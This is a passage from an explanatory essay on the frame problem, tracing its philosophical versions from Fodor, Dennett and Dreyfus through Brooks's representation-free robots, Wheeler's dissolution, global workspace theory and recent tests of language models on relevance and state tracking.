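Fodor expected this ignorance to last, perhaps until the rest of science was finished.

In a 1987 chapter, Fodor gave the difficulty a shorter name, "Hamlet's problem: when to stop thinking". Suppose a couple are deciding whether to buy a house. They have read the survey and visited twice, but they could also ask the neighbours about noise, look up plans for a new road, or visit again in the rain. Any of these might change their minds, and they cannot know which would without doing it. They have to stop at some point, but they cannot work out when from what they have learned so far. Dennett's robots both failed at this problem, R1 by stopping too soon and R1D1 by never stopping.

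By this point the problem was no longer specifically about actions. Sperber and Wilson (1996), in *Fodor's Frame Problem and Relevance Theory*, collected several descriptions of it from Fodor's chapter. Fodor described it as Hamlet's problem, but also as the problem of telling "kooky facts" from those a computation should consider, the problem of all reasoning that falls short of proof, and the problem of formalising our intuitions about what counts as relevant evidence. Someone could solve one of these without solving the others. Sperber and Wilson asked whether Fodor's problem was "well posed in the first place", and the differences between his descriptions are one reason to share their doubt.

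### Access and search

Premise 3 is weaker than it looks, because a process can have access to a huge amount of information and still examine very little of it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of typing "banana" and "mandolin" into a search engine, which finds every page containing both words in a fraction of a second. The search engine uses an index, so it does not need to read billions of pages each time. A computation is slow when it processes a lot of information, and it may need to process only a little even when it can access all of it.

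According to the encyclopedia, this reply misses the real issue, which is how a thinker could work out that bananas and mandolins were the things to look up. That is a fair point, but it leaves Fodor with a weaker claim. Premises 1 to 3 were supposed to show that no ordinary computation could do this. If unrestricted access is compatible with fast search, they show only that nobody has yet explained how the search finds the right things. Some philosophers have tried to explain it. In *On Fodor's Problem*, Carruthers sketches a mind made of modules. Sentences of natural language combine the modules' results, a further mechanism generates new suppositions, and principles borrowed from how we interpret other people's speech help select the best explanation. Carruthers argues that such a system could run in a reasonable time.

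Fodor's *The Mind Doesn't Work That Way* (2000) contains an argument that does not depend on time. In classical computation, a program responds only to a symbol's form, which stays the same whatever other symbols surround it. But how much a thought complicates a plan depends on the plan. The thought that there will be no wind tomorrow complicates a plan to sail to Chicago but not a plan to drive there. Since people take such complications into account, Fodor concluded that their thinking responds to something that a symbol's form does not determine.

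Ludwig and Schneider (2008), in *Fodor's Challenge to the Classical Computational Theory of Mind*, reply that the argument is self-defeating because Fodor's own definitions contradict its premise that a fixed feature of a thought could only add a fixed amount of complication to every plan. A program that compares the sentence "there will be no wind tomorrow" with each step of a plan will find a conflict with sailing and none with driving, although the sentence is the same in both cases. Ludwig and Schneider distinguish this argument from the problem of relevance, which is how the program came to consider the wind when the example assumes it already had the sentence.

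### Letting sleeping dogs lie

McDermott thought AI programs already had a good enough way to update their beliefs, which he called the "sleeping dog" strategy. When something happens, the program updates the entries for whatever has changed and leaves the rest alone. A robot that takes a cup out of a cupboard updates the position of the cup and the contents of the cupboard. It does not examine its entry for the room temperature, even to decide that it is irrelevant, so it avoids R2D1's mistake.

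The robot will be wrong if there was a spoon in the cup. McDermott replied that people make such mistakes too, even when they have all the information they need, as beginners at chess often do. His 1987 chapter, *We've Been Framed: Or, Why AI Is Innocent of the Frame Problem*, described a widespread belief that machines have special difficulty in matching people, who supposedly make all the useful inferences in a situation and none of the useless ones. If people can't do this either, the failure is not specific to AI.

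Fodor objected that the strategy assumes that most things stay the same, and that this depends on what one counts as a thing that can change. He invented the fridgeon to make the point. A particle is a fridgeon at a given moment if and only if Fodor's fridge is switched on at that moment:

Fridgeon(*x*, *t*) ≡ Particle(*x*, *t*) ∧ FridgeOn(*t*)

Fodor defined a "fridgeon" as any particle that exists while his fridge is on, so switching on the fridge turns every particle in the universe into a fridgeon. By this measure, an everyday action changes almost everything. Programmers leave fridgeons out of their programs, but Fodor complained that they decide case by case which properties to include, without any principle.

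The example resembles a puzzle by the philosopher Nelson Goodman. Something is "grue" if it is green before some chosen future date or blue after it. Every emerald examined so far has been green, so every one has also been grue. The evidence seems to support "all emeralds are grue" just as strongly as "all emeralds are green", but the two predict different colours after the date. The law of inertia has the same problem. If we assume that an emerald stays green, it will still be green after the date, but if we assume that it stays grue, it will turn blue. The law gives sensible results only when we apply it to suitable properties, and it does not specify which properties those are.

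This is only a small problem for AI as engineering. As the encyclopedia points out, logicians can describe the effect on fridgeons concisely. A program that contains the definition above only has to record whether the fridge is on, and can work out whether any particle is a fridgeon if someone asks. Sperber and Wilson add that people do not think in such terms because nothing further follows from a particle being a fridgeon. If you learn that some food has been in the fridge, however, you can infer that it will keep longer and taste different, and those facts have consequences of their own. They admit that useless concepts, such as those of astrology, can also be rich in consequences, but argue that evolution mostly favoured roughly true theories because those help an animal to control its surroundings.

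None of this supplies the general principle Fodor asked for. But people chose useful properties long before Goodman showed how hard the choice is to justify, and a programmer can do the same.

### Must a thinker consider everything relevant?

Many critics thought Fodor's standard for rational thought was too high. Sperber and Wilson describe a cook who decides to make Granny osso buco, a veal dish, because she likes Italian food, praises a restaurant that specialises in osso buco, and has complained about always getting kedgeree. The cook doesn't think of decades of other evidence about her tastes, including a remark that good veal is impossible to find. Sperber and Wilson conclude that people use some of the relevant evidence available to them, but never all of it. This is an example of bounded rationality, in which a thinker weighs the benefit of more thought against the effort it takes.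 The dissertation *Frame Problems, Fodor's Challenge, and Practical Reason* likewise traces Fodor's argument to a standard of rationality that nothing could meet.

Steven Pinker made a related criticism in *So how does the mind work*. Fodor modelled the central system on science, but science is the work of a whole community over many centuries. Connecting the cedars with the radiation, for example, took longer than planning a dinner does. If individual common sense achieves much less than science, a computational theory has less to explain.

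Dietrich and Fields went further and argued that no physical system could do what Fodor described. Nobody can know in advance which facts bear on a question. When biologists rediscovered Gregor Mendel's work on heredity early in the twentieth century, they took it for an alternative to Darwin's theory, and its relevance to evolution became obvious only later. Any rule for discarding information may therefore discard something relevant, and a thinker that had to catch everything relevant would have to examine every fact in the universe. Updating beliefs raises a similar difficulty. People generate most of their beliefs, such as the belief that there are no horses on the moon, when needed instead of storing them. Nobody could generate them all to check against each new piece of information.

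Dietrich and Fields proposed that the mind uses a "promiscuous" search as well as the obvious guides to relevance. In this search, the mind compares a new idea almost indiscriminately with beliefs that resemble it in slight, superficial ways. The search will miss a great deal, but it can make connections that a fixed rule of relevance would exclude. Dietrich and Fields only outlined the proposal.

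Their impossibility argument defeats Fodor only if he meant that the mind must miss nothing relevant. Nobody manages that, so there would be no success to explain. In 1987, though, he required a thinker to use "a nonarbitrary sample" of the relevant evidence, and a sample can be nonarbitrary without being complete, as in an opinion poll. If he meant this weaker requirement, the problem survives, because people overlook plenty but still do far better than they would by consulting their memories at random.

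Fodor's answer to bounded rationality relies on this weaker version. A thinker can use a heuristic, or rule of thumb, to consider only part of what it knows, but a good heuristic has to include the relevant things. A program that considered only the first three facts in its memory would be fast but useless. The fact that people have limits does not explain how they choose so well what to consider.

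Sperber and Wilson tried to meet this demand. They define a piece of information as more relevant the more it affects what someone believes and the less effort it takes to process. For example, to someone with a lottery ticket, "you have won $500" is more relevant than a convoluted sentence that is logically equivalent to it. The mind cannot compare all the possibilities, so it starts with whatever is easiest to notice and remember. It then puts more effort into the lines of thought that are producing results. This gives an answer to Hamlet's problem, because several lines compete at any time and you stop pursuing one when another seems likely to produce more.

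On this account the mind does not need to know in advance what is relevant, but the facts that come to mind most easily must be relevant fairly often. Sperber and Wilson attribute this tendency to evolution and learning. They also assume that memory groups together facts that are likely to be useful at the same time, but they say they have no theory of memory. They have therefore moved the difficulty from the rules of reasoning to the organisation of memory. This is some progress, because psychologists can test how memory is organised, while it is unclear what experiment would test Fodor's ideal of rationality.

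### Dreyfus's regress

Some AI researchers tried to organise knowledge by storing stereotypes of familiar situations. Minsky called them "frames", using the word in a different sense, and Roger Schank called them "scripts". A script for a birthday party might lead a program to expect presents and a cake and to ignore the carpet. Dennett thought such programs did well as long as events followed the script, but otherwise repeated routines that no longer served any purpose, much as an insect does.

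Dreyfus asked how the program would know which script to use. Relevance depends on context. In the encyclopedia's example of the cup in the cupboard, a robot making tea needs to know that the cup is now available for filling, while one cleaning the cupboard needs to know that the shelf under the cup is now exposed. A programmer could list what is relevant to each task, but the robot would still have to recognise which situation it was in. It might conclude from a boiling kettle that someone wants tea, but the kettle is evidence of this only in some circumstances, which the robot would also have to recognise. Dreyfus concluded that if a machine can recognise a context only by features it has already picked out as relevant, it faces "a regress of contexts".

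A regress of this sort is harmless if it stops somewhere. McCarthy's note to Dennett suggests a way to stop it, though he was writing about a different puzzle. In Lewis Carroll's story of Achilles and the tortoise, which Douglas Hofstadter had retold, the tortoise demands a justification for a basic rule of logic, then a justification for that, and so on. McCarthy thought Achilles should have said that he followed the rule because he was built that way. Similarly, a robot might respond to smoke or a low battery because of how it is built, without first judging that these things are relevant. It could then use the context it recognises from them to guide what it looks at next.

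The regress argument therefore rules out only a machine that must justify every judgement of relevance by another one. It leaves open whether a built-in starting point can be good enough. Dreyfus doubted that it could be for classical AI, whose successes had come in chess and other small worlds where programmers knew in advance everything that could matter. People, by contrast, cope with situations that nobody listed for them. He concluded that a thinker must be able to respond to what matters without any internal representation of the world. Salay, in *Why Dreyfus' Frame Problem Argument Cannot Justify Anti-Representational AI*, considers this conclusion hasty.

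### Had the philosophers changed the subject?

Fodor remarked that the frame problem was too important to leave to "the hackers", and Hayes retorted that Fodor "doesn't know the frame problem from a bunch of bananas". Hayes had some right to complain, since he was one of the two people who had named the problem. The logical problem is how to write axioms, and even a perfect solution would not help R2D1. Nor would a logician get a compact set of axioms from a perfect theory of relevance.

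Lormand (1998), in *Frame Problem*, agrees with Hayes and McDermott that the philosophers' problems resemble the original only superficially, but he adds that philosophers and scientists must still solve these problems to explain human thought as computation. Separating the versions too neatly also carries some risk. According to *The frame problem blues. Once more, with feeling* (1994), some writers divided the problem into parts and then declared that the hard parts were not the real frame problem. Dennett had foreseen this, and suggested that if a solution to the narrow problem only pushes the difficulty elsewhere, the name "frame problem" should go to the difficulty that remains.

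The table separates the main versions of the frame problem. Few of these writers said exactly what would satisfy them, so most entries in the last column are inferences from the questions they asked. The philosopher John Haugeland, whose version is in the table, wrote about the problem alongside Dennett and Fodor in 1987.

| Version | Who raised it | What would count as solving it |
|---|---|---|
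| Logical: how to state what an action changes without listing everything it leaves unchanged | McCarthy and Hayes (1969) | A compact set of axioms that gives the right conclusions |
| Computational: how to work out an action's effects without checking everything else | McDermott (1987) | An updating method whose cost depends on how much changes, however much the system knows |
| Side effects: how to keep track of important ones without constantly checking for them | Haugeland (1987) | A robot that notices the bomb on the wagon and spends no time on the walls |
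| Ignoring: how to use the right knowledge in time and ignore the rest | Dennett | A robot that copes with everyday tasks and their surprises, and an account of how people do it |
| Hamlet's problem: when to stop thinking | Fodor (1987) | On the strict reading, a way to miss nothing relevant, which Dietrich and Fields argue is impossible; on the looser one, an explanation of how people choose what to consider |
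| Vocabulary: which properties we may assume will persist | Fodor (1987) | A principle that admits colour and position but excludes fridgeons |
| Globality: how thinking can respond to features that depend on context | Fodor (2000) | An account of how a program can do this with symbols whose form stays fixed |
| Regress: how to recognise a context without already knowing what is relevant | Dreyfus | A starting point that needs no earlier judgement of relevance and works in unfamiliar situations |

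## Did robots that keep no model of the world escape the problem?

A robot that stores a description of the world has to work out how each action affects that description. In the mid-1980s Rodney Brooks, a roboticist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, began building robots that stored no such description. He made the general case for them in papers published in 1991, including "Intelligence without Representation". Dreyfus and another philosopher, Michael Wheeler, later disagreed about whether such robots also showed how to dissolve the problem of relevance.

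### Sensing instead of storing

Mobile robots of the time usually built a model of their surroundings from sensor data, used it to plan a series of actions, and then carried out the plan. The best-known example was Shakey, which engineers in California built in the late 1960s. It pushed large painted blocks around a few bare, carefully lit rooms. Its planner used the 1971 method that Dennett criticised with the example of the turkey on the plate.

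Brooks (1990), in *Elephants Don't Play Chess*, blamed the frame problem on AI's reliance on symbols. He argued that a robot could consult its sensors instead, because "the world is its own best model". The world is always up to date and contains every detail, so the robot only has to sense the right things often enough.

Brooks built the control program in layers. Each layer connects sensors to motors and produces its own behaviour, so a builder can get one layer working before adding the next. A higher layer can override a lower one by replacing the messages on one of its wires. In most of these robots, the override lapsed after about 0.08 seconds unless the higher layer kept sending messages.

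The first of the robots, Allen, used sonar and had three layers:

- The bottom layer avoided obstacles. It treated every sonar echo as a push away from the object, with a strength proportional to 1/*d*² at distance *d*, and added the pushes together. If there was a wall one metre to the left and a chair two metres to the right, the pushes would have strengths of 1 and 1/4, so Allen would move to the right. A separate reflex stopped it if something was directly ahead.
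- The middle layer made it wander. About every ten seconds it chose a random direction and combined this with the pushes from obstacles.
- The top layer looked for distant places and headed for them. Avoiding obstacles took Allen off course, so this layer measured how far the robot had actually travelled and corrected the heading.

Suppose someone moves the chair while Allen is crossing the room. A robot like Shakey stores the chair's position. It needs a frame axiom, a rule that its own movement leaves the chair where it was, and even with that rule the stored position is now wrong. Allen stores no facts about chairs. Its next echo comes from wherever the chair is now, and the push changes accordingly. Allen therefore needs no frame axioms, and the logical frame problem never arises for it.

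But Allen also cannot do what McCarthy wanted, which was to work out in advance whether a plan would succeed. A robot can sense only the present, and a plan concerns future situations. Brooks's approach therefore removes the logical problem only for robots that don't need to predict anything.

Sensors can miss even what is there now. *On Three-Layer Architectures* (Gat, 1998) gives the example of a wall that reflects sonar away from the robot and so seems to vanish. A robot without memory may drive into it. A robot would do better to remember the wall it detected a moment ago and conclude that it is probably still there. That inference relies on the law of inertia, although Gat does not use the term.

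Some of Brooks's own robots did have a memory. One of them, Toto, built a map by assigning a small program to each landmark it found and linking the programs for neighbouring landmarks. Such a map is useful only if landmarks mostly stay where they are. Müller (2007), in *Is there a Future for AI without Representation?*, argues that Brooks's systems have as much or as little representation as traditional AI, and that their distinguishing feature is their lack of central control. That fits Toto, whose map was spread over many programs with no central controller.

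### Wheeler's dissolution

*Cognition in Context* (Wheeler 2008) developed an argument from a 2005 book that this kind of robotics could also help dissolve the philosophers' problem. The argument begins with Dreyfus's diagnosis that AI wrongly pictured the mind as first receiving neutral data and then working out what matters. Dreyfus followed the German philosopher Martin Heidegger, who pointed out that we hear a motorcycle, and need an artificial frame of mind to hear a "pure noise". A thinker that is always in a meaningful situation avoids Dreyfus's regress, which arises for a machine that starts with neutral data.

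Wheeler thought this was incomplete because it did not explain how a machine could already be in a meaningful situation. He drew a comparison with chemistry, where some early chemists had trouble measuring the weight of phlogiston, a substance supposedly released in burning. The difficulty disappeared when Lavoisier explained burning without phlogiston. Wheeler argued that cognitive science likewise has no good reason to abandon the old picture of thought until someone offers a workable alternative.

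His main example was a robot that Barbara Webb built to model how a female cricket finds a mate. The cricket's eardrum vibrates more strongly on the side nearer to a sound, so she can reach a singing male by repeatedly turning towards that side. She also has to ignore other sounds. Two nerve cells, one for each ear, connect her hearing to her movements. Their activity fades at a rate that matches the rhythm of the male's song, so a sound with the wrong rhythm does not make her move.

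Dennett's R2D1 had to examine each irrelevant fact before ignoring it, whereas the cricket ignores other songs without classifying them as irrelevant. Her mechanism doesn't need to identify the context because it works only in the right one. This kind of built-in starting point would stop Dreyfus's regress.

Unlike Dreyfus, Wheeler accepted that such mechanisms could contain representations. He described a robot that heads for a light while avoiding obstacles. Its main visual system detects only motion, so it is blind when the robot stands still. During each movement, the robot makes a temporary map of the directions of obstacles, which it uses to choose its next heading. The map does not record the shapes or absolute positions of objects. Wheeler thought the problem came from neutral descriptions that need a further judgement of relevance, whereas this map is already specific to the task.

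### One context and many

The cricket's mechanism performs only one task, and evolution determined what is relevant to it. Wheeler therefore divided the problem in two. The intra-context problem is how a machine can act appropriately and flexibly within one context. The inter-context problem is how it can do so when new contexts keep arising and nobody can say how many there might be.

Suppose you are making tea when a child comes in with a cut finger. Until then, the tap mattered as a way to fill the kettle, and the clean tea towel hardly mattered. Now you need the tap to rinse the cut and the towel to press on it. A builder could give a robot one mechanism for making tea and another for first aid, but not one for every situation that might come up. The robot would also need a way to tell which mechanism should be in control, and this depends on the context, so the regress may return.

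Engineers had already met a small version of this difficulty. Gat quotes a 1991 criticism of Brooks's method by Hartley, who found that similar states of the world "could mean different things depending on the context". Another of Brooks's robots, Herbert, shows how this can happen. It collected empty drinks cans from offices, and the parts of its program that produced its behaviour did not send each other messages. When Herbert had lined up with a can, its wheels stopped, and its arm started to move because they had stopped. This works if the robot only stops for cans. If it also had to stop to let people pass, its arm would start reaching for a can that was not there.

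Wheeler proposed to solve the problem with a system whose parts continually change one another. He pointed to GasNets, artificial neural networks in which neurons send signals along connections and also release simulated gases. The gases spread through the network and change how other neurons respond, which in turn affects the release of gas. This lets a small network reorganise itself while it runs. Researchers used artificial evolution to produce GasNets that controlled robots in simple homing and discrimination tasks.

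Wheeler admitted that the evidence was far from decisive. A machine that moves between contexts probably has to reorganise itself, and GasNets show one way to do so. But the machine also has to reorganise in a way that suits the new context, and a network's success at the tasks it evolved for does not show that it would.

### Dreyfus and the rabbit's brain

In *Why Heideggerian AI Failed*, Dreyfus (2007) welcomed Brooks's rejection of internal models but argued that Brooks's robots "finesse rather than solve the frame problem". They respond to a few features of the environment that their builders chose in advance, and they don't learn that something else has become important. Dreyfus made the same criticism of Pengi, a program by Philip Agre and David Chapman that played a computer game about penguins kicking blocks of ice. Pengi responded to what a block could be used for at a given moment,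 but its programmers had fixed all the possible uses.

Brooks hoped to work up from insect-like robots to more intelligent ones. Kirsh (1991), in *Today the earwig, tomorrow man?*, agreed that a surprising amount of intelligent activity needs no reasoning, but thought a creature could go only so far without concepts. In the 1990s Brooks and Dennett started work on a humanoid robot called Cog, which, according to Dreyfus, achieved none of its goals. Dennett told Dreyfus that the project had been making progress on all of them, but slowly, because it lacked graduate students.

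Dreyfus also objected to the representations in Wheeler's account, because a robot that has several of them must work out which one is relevant. Wheeler replied that a map like the light-seeking robot's is part of a mechanism that already fits its context. This answers Dreyfus for a single context, but his objection is still a good one when there are many contexts with a different map for each.

Dreyfus preferred an account by the neuroscientist Walter Freeman, who studied the brains of active rabbits. When a hungry rabbit sniffs around and finds food, connections between neurons in its olfactory bulb, a part of the brain that processes smells, grow stronger. The next time the rabbit is looking for food and meets a similar smell, activity across the whole bulb settles into a characteristic pattern. Freeman called such patterns attractors. The brain tends towards an attractor from many different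 starting points, as a ball rolls to the bottom of a bowl wherever you release it.

According to Freeman, the pattern reflects what the smell means to the rabbit given its past experience, not just the smell itself. When the rabbit learns a new smell, all the other patterns shift slightly. On this view, the smell of a carrot produces a state that already reflects the rabbit's experience with carrots and makes the rabbit ready to eat, without a search through stored facts about carrots. This answers Dreyfus's complaint about Brooks, because the rabbit learns what matters and its needs influence what it learns.

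Dreyfus argued that people acquire a similar sensitivity. A teacher learns to ignore chalk dust in the corners of a classroom but to open a window when the room gets too warm. The teacher also takes for granted that writing on the board has no effect on the windows, even when the words are "open windows". So the problem does not arise in a familiar context, but Dreyfus conceded that it "reasserts itself when we need to change contexts". He suggested that other situations that have mattered in the past remain at the edge of our experience and can draw our attention. In Freeman's model, the whole set of attractors collapses and forms again with each sniff, which may keep the rabbit from getting stuck in one of them.

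This explanation does not fit one of Dreyfus's own examples very well. People who bet on horses usually consider things like a horse's age and past performance, but they can also see that it matters if the horse is allergic to goldenrod, or if the jockey has just had a fight with the owner. Past relevance explains why they think of the horse's age, but not how someone who has never come across an allergic horse can see that the goldenrod beside the track matters. Fodor's argument was about this kind of connection, between things that nobody has connected before.

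Dreyfus left other gaps. Freeman did not claim to know in detail how learning forms an attractor. The attractor also does not determine how the rabbit reaches the carrot, so Dreyfus suggested adding a form of reinforcement learning, in which the brain learns which movements lead to a reward. The largest gap was that what matters to people depends on their bodies, needs and culture. Dreyfus concluded that a machine would need a detailed model of all these to act intelligently in our world, and he saw no chance of anyone building one. This was long before language models, some of which now control robots. So even if Dreyfus had explained why the frame problem does not arise for people, engineers would still have had to solve it.

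### Specialists working in parallel

Murray Shanahan and the psychologist Bernard Baars tried to deal with relevance without giving up computation. In *Applying global workspace theory to the frame problem* (2005), they considered how a process such as reasoning by analogy selects what it needs from everything a person knows. They called this question "somewhat ill-posed" because it assumes that the process has to make the selection itself. They asked instead how the relevant information becomes available to the process.

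Their answer comes from Baars's theory that the brain contains many specialist processes and a shared workspace. In one version it works like this:

1. All the specialists respond to the current situation at the same time, and each gives its own information a score for relevance.
2. The information with the highest score enters the workspace.
3. The workspace sends it to all the specialists, which take it into account in the next round.

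A specialist for elephant shapes is always running, and it produces a high score when an inkblot looks like an elephant. Someone who sees an elephant in the blot therefore does not have to check other possibilities, such as a face or a butterfly, one at a time.

If R2D1 worked this way, its plan to pull out the wagon would go to every specialist at once. One for explosives might produce a high score, while one for wall colours would produce a low one. The specialists still examine everything, which Dennett had hoped to avoid, but they work in parallel, so this need not take long.

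Shanahan and Baars supported this with computer models that search memory for analogies. In one model, the worst-case time on an ordinary serial computer is proportional to *n*²*m*⁴, where *n* is the number of stored cases and *m* is the size of the largest one. A memory with ten times as many cases could therefore take 100 times as long to search. Another model compares each case with the current problem separately. If every case has its own processor, the time for these comparisons depends on *m* but not on *n*, although adding cases requires adding processors. Shanahan and Baars thought that a brain with 100 billion neurons had room for this much parallelism.

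They also cited brain scans in which words that people consciously saw activated large areas of the brain, while the same words, when hidden from awareness, activated only the areas that process written words. The scans support the idea that the brain distributes some information widely, but they do not show that the brain picks the relevant information.

Shanahan and Baars concluded that their proposal had "dissolved" the frame problem. It does answer Fodor's worry about the time needed to search everything a person knows. But it relies on the specialists to give the right scores, and the right score depends on the task, as in the example of the cup and the cupboard. The workspace can broadcast the current task to every specialist, which helps if they have already learned how that task affects their scores. With an unfamiliar task, the problem of deciding what is relevant remains, because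 the specialists have not learned how to set their scores for it.

They also set aside the question of how far a thinker should follow the consequences of its beliefs. Yet Dennett's first robot, R1, failed because it didn't follow them far enough. Finding stored facts quickly doesn't help a thinker that hasn't yet worked out the important one.

### Changing the task

Robot builders had meanwhile learned how hard it was to give a robot a new task. Gat found no record of the robot Herbert ever fetching a can without a mistake, and by 1998 no other robot with Brooks's architecture had matched its abilities. One possible reason was that the higher layers interfered with the inner workings of the lower ones, so a small change to a lower layer could force a redesign of the whole program. Brooks himself had listed combining more than about a dozen behaviours as an unsolved problem.

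Tooth, a small robot completed in 1989, used layers that gave each other advice instead of overriding each other. It picked up foam coffee cups and took them to a light, and ran dozens of trials without failing. But its builders had to rewrite its control program to give it a different job, so they had to decide again what was relevant each time the task changed.

At about the same time, three groups, including Gat's, independently developed a similar remedy. They kept a fast layer that reacts to the sensors with little or no memory. They added a sequencer above it, which records what has happened and chooses the next reaction, and a slower planner that makes predictions. They also designed the fast layer to detect its own failures so that the other layers could respond. This comes close to Dennett's minimal goal of a robot that can be surprised.

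The planner brings back the logical frame problem, but by then logicians had methods for handling it, such as Reiter's. They had no comparable method for deciding what is relevant, and in Gat's design people still choose which aspects of the world the robot tracks. The robot can switch between tasks they have prepared it for, but someone has to make those choices again for other tasks.

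## Have language models settled the question of relevance?

The robots of the 1980s and 1990s depended on people to decide which parts of the world mattered to each task. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can take on new tasks without anyone deciding this for them. Someone can describe a flooded kitchen and get sensible advice about the fuse box, even though no programmer listed fuse boxes as relevant to floods. In *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, Heylighen (2026) argues that such systems have "side-stepped the frame problem".

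### Learned attention

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it calculates a probability for every possible next token and adds one of the likelier ones to the text. Almost all current models use the transformer, a design from 2017. Its main component, attention, determines how much each earlier token influences the calculation.

Suppose a story says that Anna was filling the kettle on Tuesday when a child came in with a cut finger, and continues "Anna turned on the tap to". Attention works roughly like this:

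1. The network represents each token as a long list of numbers.
2. From each list it calculates three others, called the query, the key and the value. Loosely, the query describes what would be useful at this point in the text, the key describes what a token has to offer, and the value is the information the token passes on.
3. It compares the query of the latest token, "to", with the key of every token so far. Each comparison gives a score.
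4. It converts the scores into weights that add up to 1. A token with score *s* gets a weight proportional to e^*s*.
5. It adds up the values in proportion to these weights, and uses the total to update the numbers for "to".

If "finger" scores 2, "kettle" 1 and "Tuesday" 0, and we ignore the other tokens, their weights are 67%, 24% and 9%. "Finger" has the most influence, so "rinse" becomes more likely than "fill" as the next word. A real model repeats these steps in many layers, each with many sets of queries and keys, and most of those sets are harder to interpret than the one in this example.

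Nobody chooses the scores; they depend on the network's parameters, which are numbers that training adjusts. During training, the network predicts the next token in a vast amount of human-written text, and after each batch an algorithm changes the parameters slightly to make the correct tokens more probable. People who write about a cut finger often go on to write about rinsing it, so the network predicts better when its parameters give weight to the finger.

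A rule about relevance would be something like "if someone is hurt, consider the tap, the towel and the telephone". Dreyfus objected that a machine must first recognise that the rule applies, and may need another rule for that. A transformer doesn't need a separate step to recognise the situation, because the words "cut finger" change the scores directly. The regress of rules stops at the parameters, much as McCarthy thought Achilles could have stopped the tortoise in Lewis Carroll's story by saying he was built that way.

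The network calculates a score even for irrelevant tokens such as "Tuesday", whereas Dennett wanted a system that ignores what is irrelevant without examining it. In the standard design, a text of 1,000 tokens requires about 500,000 scores for each set of queries and keys. But each score takes only a little arithmetic, and computer chips calculate many of them at once, which resembles the parallel specialists that Shanahan and Baars proposed. Facts learned in training, such as that water cleans a wound, are spread over the network's parameters rather than listed separately, so the network never has to search through them one at a time.

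Heylighen points out that if an answer has 500 words from a vocabulary of 10,000, there are 10,000^500, or 10^2000, possible answers, which is too many for any computer to evaluate. A model that picks one word at a time compares 10,000 options 500 times, for a total of only five million comparisons. However, a program that picked its words at random would also avoid evaluating 10^2000 answers, so the count doesn't explain why the model succeeds. It succeeds because the words it rates as probable are usually relevant.

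Heylighen's other example is chess, which has about 30^60 possible sequences of moves. Dreyfus considered chess one of the easy cases because programmers know in advance everything that can matter in a game. Handling a huge number of known possibilities is a different problem from noticing one that nobody listed.

### Tests of relevance and change

In *Evaluating Large Language Models on the Frame and Symbol Grounding Problems*, Oka (2025) tested language models directly on the frame problem. The model acts as a city guide and is given ten facts, including a broken-down car, children playing in a square, an apartment building that could collapse at any moment, mimosa in bloom and train delays. A visitor wants to go to the library. The model has to suggest a route and say which facts affect it and which can be ignored. The prompt then adds that the path near the café is closed and that the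 visitor also wants to take a train to a museum afterwards, so the train delays, which hardly mattered before, become relevant.

Oka tested 13 model versions five times each. ChatGPT-4o marked every answer out of 60, on criteria such as selecting relevant information and adapting to the changes. OpenAI's o3 averaged 53.6, ChatGPT-4o 47.0, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash 44.6 and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet 41.0. Small models that anyone can download did much worse. The best averaged 28.0, and Meta's Llama 3.2 1B averaged 2.6. Oka concluded that some models may be acquiring the abilities the problem requires.

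The marks are weak evidence. One of the models under test marked the answers, and no people did. It ranked itself second, although it did not see the models' names. More importantly, the prompt lists the ten facts, so the model only has to sort them. Dennett's first robot failed because it never considered that the bomb would come along with the wagon. Asking it "does it matter that the bomb is on the wagon?" would have removed most of the difficulty.

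In *ProRAC*, Wu and Liu (2025) returned to the older question of what an action changes. They used puzzles about tasks such as stacking blocks or moving crates by truck. Each puzzle gives a starting state and a series of actions, and the goal is to work out what is true at the end. Their method, also called ProRAC, has a language model work through the actions one at a time. For each action, a fresh prompt contains the current state and a plain-language description of what every action requires and does. The model checks that the action is possible and writes out the new state, which goes into the next prompt.

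On a set of block puzzles with at most five actions, GPT-4o answered between 89% and 97% of questions correctly when asked directly, depending on the type of question, and 100% with ProRAC. On a harder set with up to 19 actions, ProRAC's effect varied by domain. In one domain, it raised GPT-4o's accuracy on questions about the effects of actions from 45.5% to 91.3%. In another, which describes every connection between a large number of places, GPT-4o's accuracy in tracking the whole state fell from 80% to 53% with ProRAC.

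Wu and Liu sorted the models' mistakes and found that they resembled three problems familiar to logicians:

- Sometimes an object that had nothing to do with an action changed anyway, or one that should have changed stayed the same. Wu and Liu connect this with the frame problem.
- Models overlooked indirect effects, as in the ramification problem. After moving a block from the top of another block to the table, a model might fail to record that the lower block now had nothing on it.
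- Models ignored the stated conditions for an action or invented extra ones, and so rejected actions that were possible. Wu and Liu relate this to the qualification problem.

Language models' errors in tracking objects resemble the frame problem in their symptoms more than in their cause. McCarthy and Hayes lacked an axiom they needed to prove that the telephone was still there, whereas a language model that loses track of a block has usually had all the information it needed. An answer set solver would get such a puzzle right every time once someone had translated it into logic. The mistakes show that the models were unreliable at keeping track of facts, which is a different weakness from being unable to tell which facts matter.

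The models in both tests are now out of date, as are most of those covered in *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures*, a survey by Song, Han and Goodman (2026). However, some of the failures it collects concern relevance. Irrelevant information in a prompt could disrupt a model's reasoning. Earlier information interfered with the retrieval of later updates much more than it does in people, and models often kept following a learned pattern after the context had changed. That last failure is close to what Wheeler called the inter-context problem.

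### Open-ended work

Paid work is a better test than a list of ten facts, because clients leave most of what matters unsaid. Someone who orders a floor plan may not mention that two doors must not collide when they open. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., 2025) measured how often AI agents completed real freelance projects at least as well as a human professional. In October 2025, the best agent did so on 2.5% of projects. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 in November 2026, and about 21% for two other recent models.

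An agent on such a project has to work out what the client would care about and decide when the work is finished, which is a practical form of Hamlet's problem. The index does not measure judgment of relevance separately from skill, so an agent that noticed everything that mattered may still fail because it draws badly. Successes are easier to interpret, since an agent that regularly overlooked important requirements could hardly match a professional in two projects out of five.

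Language models have also begun to control robots. In *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?*, Artificial Analysis (2026), a firm that tests AI models, gave several general-purpose models a simulated humanoid body and ten tasks. The best model, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 attempts. A general model can be given a new job in words, whereas the builders of Tooth, the cup-collecting robot of 1989, had to rewrite its control program for each new job. But ten tasks in a simulation are far from the open-ended world Dreyfus had in mind.

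### Was the capacity impossible?

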